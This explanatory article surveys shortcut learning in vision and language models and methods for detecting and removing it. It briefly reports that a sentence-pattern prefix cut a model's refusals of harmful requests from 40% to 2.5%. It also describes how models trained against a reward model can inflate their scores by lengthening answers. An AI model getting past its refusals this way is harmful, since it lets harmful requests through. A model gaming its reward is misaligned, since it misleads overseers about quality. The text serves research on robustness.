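| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Choosing the largest gap for each object exaggerates the typical effect, although the gaps were larger than those from a random baseline. Pictures without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as the object being partly hidden. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) similarly object in *UNMASK* that comparing pictures with and without a cue measures a correlation rather than the cue's causal effect.

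Another experiment removes some of this doubt. Before the model processed each picture, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. Differences in the object's visibility can't explain that gap, because the object had been removed.

Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, had a smaller recognition gap than Qwen2-VL on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but a larger one on 100 ImageNet classes (13.8 against 6.7). Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, since they may have found a stronger cue for one model than for another. The open models are fairly small, and none of the five is among the strongest available in 2026, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in leading systems.

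### Language models and sentence patterns

A language model can associate a topic with the grammar of the sentences in which it usually appears. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

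One controlled study trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, and the model had to supply the second item of the pair.

| Parameters | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, antonyms | Usual pattern, random words | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 24% | 42% |
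| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 40% |

Replacing key words with their antonyms hardly affected the answers, but using another subject area's pattern roughly halved accuracy. Because the pattern mattered, the models can't simply have memorised the pairs. They didn't rely on grammar alone, since they usually failed when given random words with the right parts of speech, unlike in the Paris example. The largest model handled paraphrases within the same area better than the smallest (84% against 53%), but it was no better with another area's pattern. The experiment shows that a larger model doesn't necessarily overcome a link between area and pattern, but the link was perfect in this training set, so the results don't show how often ordinary text contains such links.

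Evidence on finished models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Sentiment140, a set of tweets labeled by mood. They counted a sentence pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar otherwise. After they replaced some words with synonyms, accuracy was 69% on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones. Sorting patterns this way makes a gap likely whatever its cause, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on a similar one. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know what data the model was trained on. They also didn't test reasoning models.

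The researchers also found that sentence patterns can affect refusals. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. It refused only 2.5% when each request began with a phrase whose pattern came from reasoning exercises, which contain no refusals. A phrase from mathematics exercises raised refusals to 48%, so an unfamiliar combination of pattern and subject doesn't always reduce them.

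Some evidence also suggests that broader pretraining helps. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, then edited sentences to remove surface patterns without changing the correct label. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. BERT used patterns linked to contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa. The two models have similar architectures, but RoBERTa's developers pretrained it on far more text. They also changed other parts of the training, so the amount of text may not fully explain the difference.

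### Longer answers and human preferences

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, usually by assuming that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Length can become an unintended predictor when a reward model is trained on raters' choices, because thorough answers tend to be longer. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. The best-fitting reward model scores the longer one higher by ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62. Ten times as many comparisons from the same raters would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but wouldn't reduce the bonus. This is a form of label bias, since the recorded choice is a proxy for quality.

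The bonus can do more harm once developers train a language model to maximise the score. The model can raise its score by adding words until its answers are longer than any the raters compared, so the training itself creates a distribution shift.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for unintended predictors in RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for testing reward models. They used a language model to propose surface patterns, written as short computer tests, and found several that were associated with people's preferences in two separate parts of the data. For this collection, they didn't test whether any reward model uses the patterns, so the result concerns only the data. They also cite earlier work showing that spurious correlations caused by systematic annotation biases become more pronounced as datasets grow.

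### The deployment distribution of a general-purpose model

Whether a training set is broad enough depends on Q, and a general-purpose model has no single Q that its developers can state in advance. They could define Q as a mixture of uses, where use i makes up a share wᵢ of all requests and has its own distribution Qᵢ:

L(f; Q) = Σ wᵢ L(f; Qᵢ)

This average can hide serious failures. If 97% of requests concern everyday photographs and the model gets 2% of those wrong, while the other 3% concern chest X-rays and it gets 30% of those wrong, the overall error rate is only 2.8%. These shares also change as people discover what the model does well, so Q depends partly on the model.

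Developers could instead consider the use with the highest loss, but like worst-group accuracy, this covers only the cases they know about. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that some relevant groups may become clear only after deployment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants, vaccination and earlier infections changed which groups of patients mattered, so a model optimised for the groups known early on could fail on later ones.

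It is more precise to specify a separate Q for each application and test the model on it. A hospital can do this for its own X-rays, even if nobody can do it for every possible use. But the hospital usually can't inspect the pretraining data, so it may not know which unintended predictors to look for.

The intended feature can also change from one request to the next. A photograph's background is good evidence of where it was taken but poor evidence of which animal it shows. Training a general-purpose model to ignore backgrounds, lettering or people would therefore make it worse at some of its tasks. Kauffmann and colleagues accept that responding to people is useful for many purposes. They object to the networks that ignored the fish because a fish classifier built on them would have few features of the fish to work with.

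## Finding and removing an unintended predictor

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and the animal's shape is always clear. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background then give the same answer on every training picture. No method that uses only those pictures can determine which rule the designers intended.

### Two rules that always agree

Suppose two designers have identical training sets, but one wants a program that recognises animals and the other wants one that recognises terrain, using "cow" as a code for grass and "camel" as a code for sand. A training method given the same data will produce the same program for both. If that program answers "cow" for a fraction *a* of the pictures of cows on sand, its accuracy on them is *a* for the first designer and 1 − *a* for the second, so raising it for one designer lowers it equally for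 the other.

A few exceptions in the data can make the intended feature the better predictor of the labels, but only if that feature is right in most of the cases where it and the unintended feature disagree. If shape is always right and background is wrong in 1% of the pictures, shape is the better predictor. In the earlier cow and camel example, shape was right 90% of the time and background 95%, so background was the better predictor.

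Designers therefore have to supply something that the training examples lack.

| Information from outside | Use in finding a predictor | Use in removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels, such as the background of each picture | Measuring accuracy in each group | Reweighting groups, retraining the last layer |
| Several sources | Testing on a source not used in training | Invariant risk minimisation |
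| Data from deployment | Examining errors in use | Importance weighting |
| Edited examples | Checking whether an answer changes without the cue | Training on the edited examples |
| A built-in preference | Ranking suspicious features automatically | Emphasising examples that a first network gets wrong |

Methods often assume that the unintended predictor is easier to learn than the intended one, in line with simplicity bias. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. Fazla and Hashemi use the same assumption to select training pictures. Their first network amplifies whatever it learns fastest, and a second learns what the first has missed. The first network's loss is used to score how hard each picture's unintended features are to learn, and the second's loss does the same for the intended features. They report that an ordinary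 network trained on a selected 10% of the Waterbirds dataset gained 11.33 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. If the intended feature were easier to learn, these methods could push the final network towards the unintended one.

### Testing and editing a suspected cue

Researchers can test a model on data from another source without first guessing which unintended cue it uses. A drop in accuracy shows that something has changed but doesn't identify what. Accuracy may also stay high if both sources share the cue, as with patients' posture in the COVID-19 X-rays.

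Editing an example tests whether a model relies on a particular cue, such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures, but someone must suspect that cue first. The edit may also change other things in the example, so it helps to compare it with a control edit, such as swapping random patches, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, helps people find cues they don't yet suspect. It groups similar heatmaps, so a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used it to label pictures by cue. The labels were almost perfect when the cue was a bright or dark background. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, only 20% of the pictures assigned to one small group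 belonged there. They obtained no usable labels when the cue was gender. On one set of tissue slides, the clusters reflected a black bar across some of the pictures instead of the cue under study, which was the difference in colour between hospitals.

### Gradient probes for image networks

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for unintended predictors in a trained network without group labels. The method uses a separate "audit" set of pictures with ordinary class labels and examines the network's activations, the numbers that one of its internal layers produces.

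For each class, they cut patches from the pictures that the network assigns to it. They then approximate the activations a of each patch as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called concepts:

a ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uᵣwᵣ

Each wₖ is a concept and each uₖ is the amount of it present, which can't be negative. The Waterbirds experiment used ten concepts per class. One might respond to feathers and another to waves.

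Next, they take the pictures that the network misclassifies and calculate how the activations would have to change to reduce the loss L:

a′ = a − d × (gradient of L with respect to a)

Here d is the step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. If the network fails to recognise a waterbird on land, the step may switch on the "waves" concept. If it labels a landbird on water "waterbird", the step may switch that concept off. The bias score is the average of how consistently the step makes each change.

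For example, suppose the network misses 40 waterbirds, and the step switches "waves" on in 30 of them and off in 2, a net share of 0.70. Among 50 landbirds that the network labels "waterbird", the step switches the concept off in 32 and on in 2, a net share of 0.60. The score is then 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as signs of bias. On Waterbirds, background filled an average of more than 80% of the patches that most strongly activated such concepts.

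Vitry and colleagues tested whether the concepts mattered by subtracting them from the activations of new pictures. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA's hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. On coloured handwritten digits, it fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set, possibly because colour and digit shape shared the same concepts.

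The threshold of 0.55 was chosen using Waterbirds and the coloured digits, where the cue was already known. CelebA is a fairer test because the settings were reused from Waterbirds. The concepts found in CelebA were only weakly related to gender, the cue researchers usually study, and seemed to involve features such as hair length and eye make-up.

The score also depends on the assumption that the network misses waterbirds because the usual background is absent, not because the bird is hard to see. If reeds hid many of the birds, the step might switch on a feather concept, and the score could flag the intended feature. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse, so an audit set that the network classifies almost perfectly is of little use.

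### Testing for surface patterns in text

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava used to compare BERT and RoBERTa, separates patterns that predict a label from patterns that a model uses. It has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. Each comes with a short computer test that returns true or false for any sentence.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
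3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The computer test confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The final measure is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

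Δp = probability after the edit − probability before it

A clearly negative average suggests that the classifier used the pattern. A pattern can strongly predict a label in the data and still fail this test. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction were about ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the criteria for using that combination.

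Ravuru and Srivastava also tested reviews labelled positive or negative, where words that express an opinion should predict the label. None of the 13 word patterns they tested counted as an unintended predictor. Edits that changed the words but kept the opinion barely altered the classifier's predictions.

Of 100 accepted edits checked by hand, 94 had kept the correct label. But an edit can alter more than the target pattern, and the method often removes several patterns at once, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one of them. The method also can't find cues that nobody can write as a simple true-or-false test, such as a writer's style.

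### Importance weighting

Developers who know how the inputs in use differ from the training inputs can change how much each training example counts. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an input under P and Q, then

L(f; Q) = E[(q(x) / p(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) ~ P

Weighting each training example by q(x) / p(x) can correct for a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, where p(x) is the probability of input x in training and q(x) is its probability in use. This works if the relation between input and label stays the same and p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. Suppose night scenes make up 10% of the training pictures and 40% of the pictures in use. Each night scene then gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each day scene gets 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67. If the training set has no night scenes, the calculation divides by zero, and no weight can make up for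 the missing pictures.

When the link between background and label changes, developers can instead weight each group g by q(g) / p(g). This assumes that the pictures within a group look the same in training and in use, and it requires group labels.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 cow and camel pictures have the usual background and 50 do not. The two groups get equal total weight if each usual picture is weighted 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53 and each unusual one 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. In the weighted data, the background matches the animal only half the time, so it no longer helps predict the label. Shape is still right 90% of the time in both groups, so the best rule based on these two cues now uses shape and is 90% accurate in both.

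The price is a noisier estimate. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pictures that would give an average of about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

For a rule that is 90% accurate, the typical sampling error of a test on these pictures rises from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. If only five of the 1,000 pictures were unusual, the effective sample size would be about 20.

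Weighting can also fail if a flexible network memorises the 50 unusual pictures. Their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 10 makes little difference.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights treat all groups alike, even if one is much harder than the others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It looks for the classifier f that solves

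minimise over f: maximum over g of L_g(f)

where L_g(f) is the average loss in group g. The version that Sagawa and colleagues used keeps a weight for every group. After each step, it multiplies the weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.1, a group whose loss is higher than another's by 1 gains about 10.5% in relative weight at each step.

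This objective doesn't prevent memorisation either. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training fits nearly every example in every group, which leaves almost no training loss to reduce even in the worst one. They therefore combined Group DRO with early stopping or with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights. Because good training results are less reliable in small groups, they also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is an adjustable constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.03 for a group of 950 pictures and 0.14 for a group of 50.

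### Last-layer retraining

A network that relies on the background may still have learned useful features of the animal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson use this in a method called deep feature reweighting. They freeze every layer except the last, then train a new last layer on a set with the same number of examples from each group.

The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If the 50 unusual pictures consist of 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass, the balanced set can have only 100 pictures, 25 from each of the four groups. The network also should not have seen these pictures in training, since it may have memorised them.

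The table gives worst-group accuracy as Vitry and colleagues report it. They took the last three rows from the study by Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels needed | Part retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | – | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Removing concepts found by gradient probe | None | None | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | Whole network | 86.7% | 81.1% |
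| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | Whole network | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | Last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, the first two rows come from a ResNet-18 and the others from the larger ResNet-50, so the network may explain part of the gap. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network, for example, scored 60.0%. The differences are still large enough to suggest that group labels help a great deal.

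For text, the true-or-false tests from UNMASK can replace labels written by people. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to build balanced groups of online comments from CivilComments. Last-layer retraining then raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% reported earlier for groups labelled by hand. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer didn't help. It worked better to train a small model on the surface patterns alone, so that the main model would rely on them less. This method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on HANS, a test built from sentence pairs whose shared words are misleading.

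A network can have good worst-group accuracy and still contain the cue. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with Group DRO and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they kept its features fixed and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got with features from ordinary training. Adding a penalty for differences between the average features of men and women with the same hair label raised it to 64.1%. A developer who reuses a corrected network for another product may therefore bring the problem back.

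### Invariant risk minimisation

With several sources, developers can look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation splits the classifier into a part φ that extracts features and a part w that turns them into an answer. It then solves

minimise over φ and w: Σ L_e(w ∘ φ)

subject to: for every source e, no other w would give a lower L_e with the same φ

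Suppose shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in each of two sources, while background does so 95% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The best classifier under the logistic loss gives background a log-odds weight of 2.94 in the first source and 1.39 in the second, so no single w is best for both if φ includes the background. Shape has a weight of 2.20 in both, so a classifier that uses only shape satisfies the condition.

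The method works only if the unintended predictor's accuracy varies between sources, and developers may not know whether it does in theirs. If background predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in both sources, the condition would not exclude it. The condition is also hard to impose exactly on a large network, so practical versions add a penalty for violating it. Delzer and Bender note that independent benchmarks of correction methods have produced mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes did as well or better.

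### Scarce data and strong correlations

Developers can break an unintended correlation by changing the training data. If a dataset shows cows mostly on grass, developers can add photographs of cows on beaches. They can also edit existing images, as in Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in ImageNet images.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation automates the editing. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to a training picture until the classifier's output changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the edit only turned grass into sand, the teacher keeps the label "cow", and the edited picture is added to the training set. This can work even when background and label always match in the original data, because the teacher supplies the missing information.

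Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others on nine training sets. Eight had 800 training pictures, with only 8 in the smallest group, and 200 validation pictures, with only 2 in the smallest group. The ninth was a real collection of 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, in which size is correlated with maturity but doesn't define it. All the corrections started from the same ResNet-18 networks, which had already learned to rely on the unintended predictor. Two of the methods estimate a direction in the network's features that corresponds to this predictor. One removes that direction, and the other penalises the network for responding to it.

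The table averages the results over the nine training sets. For every method except the last, the researchers supplied correct group labels.

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the cue's direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalising responses to the cue's direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
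| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Last-layer retraining and Group DRO did much worse here than on Waterbirds, which suggests that their success depends on having enough examples in the small groups. But the set-up also disadvantaged both methods. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training pictures, usually 32, most of which the networks had already memorised. Group DRO had to correct an already trained network, although it normally trains one from the start.

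Counterfactual knowledge distillation had an important advantage because only it could use a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender had also led the work that introduced the method. The study is therefore good evidence that a reliable teacher is valuable when data are scarce, but weaker evidence about which method best uses the same information. Even with the teacher, the method failed on one set of tissue slides, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

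### Choosing a model without group labels

Most of these methods have settings that users usually choose by comparing worst-group or average group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. *Just Train Twice* reduces the labelling by using group labels only for validation. Ordinary validation accuracy is not a good substitute because it can favour models that use the unintended predictor.

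A handful of labels may not be enough to tell a good model from a poor one. Suppose two small groups have two validation pictures each, and a poor model has a 50% chance of being right on each picture. It gets all four right one time in 16. If developers try 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 72%.

Delzer and Bender found that validation results can be an unreliable guide to choosing settings. On the follicle pictures, the version of direction removal that did best in validation scored 76.6% on the test set, averaged across groups. A version that differed only in how it estimated the direction would have scored 81.1%, but it did not do best in validation. They suspect that Group DRO's results were more consistent partly because it had fewer settings to search.

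Group labels also help only if they describe the right cue. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may rely on something other than the labelled attribute, and that networks with different architectures or starting weights can rely on different features. They look for suspicious divisions within each class in the features of several other networks, then check which of these divisions are relevant to the network they want to correct. This method needs no group labels, but it assumes that bias-conflicting examples lie unusually close to another class.

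### Removing one cue and relying on another

Suppressing one unintended predictor can increase a model's reliance on another. The 2023 study *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Suppose cows usually appear beside a fence and camels beside a palm tree, so the nearby object indicates the right animal 92% of the time. Background is right 95% of the time and shape 90%, and the three cues are independent for a given animal. Any two cues outweigh the third, so the best classifier follows the majority. When the object is misleading, the classifier is right only if background and shape are both right, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases.

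Developers who know only about the background now reweight the pictures to make it uninformative. When the object and shape disagree, the best classifier relies on the object because it is right slightly more often. On pictures where the object is misleading, accuracy falls from 85.5% to zero. The developers' test would show equal accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds, so they would conclude that the reweighting had worked. Group labels for both cues would reveal the problem, but each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each.

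### When the removed cue was useful

Removing a predictor can also lower accuracy if its relation to the label would have lasted. In the cow and camel example, switching to the shape rule lowers accuracy by five percentage points if the backgrounds stay as they were. Designers may accept that loss if mistakes on unusual pictures are especially serious or if they expect the backgrounds to change, but they have to judge both using information from outside the training data.

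The loss may also affect the people the correction was meant to help. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two sets of text patterns for correcting a classifier of toxic comments. One set consisted only of insulting words, while the UNMASK set also included words for demographic groups. Using the UNMASK set with the method that had worked best on HANS, or a close variant of it, made BERT more accurate, for each of eight groups, on harmless comments that mentioned the group. But it also made BERT miss more of the toxic comments that mentioned these groups.
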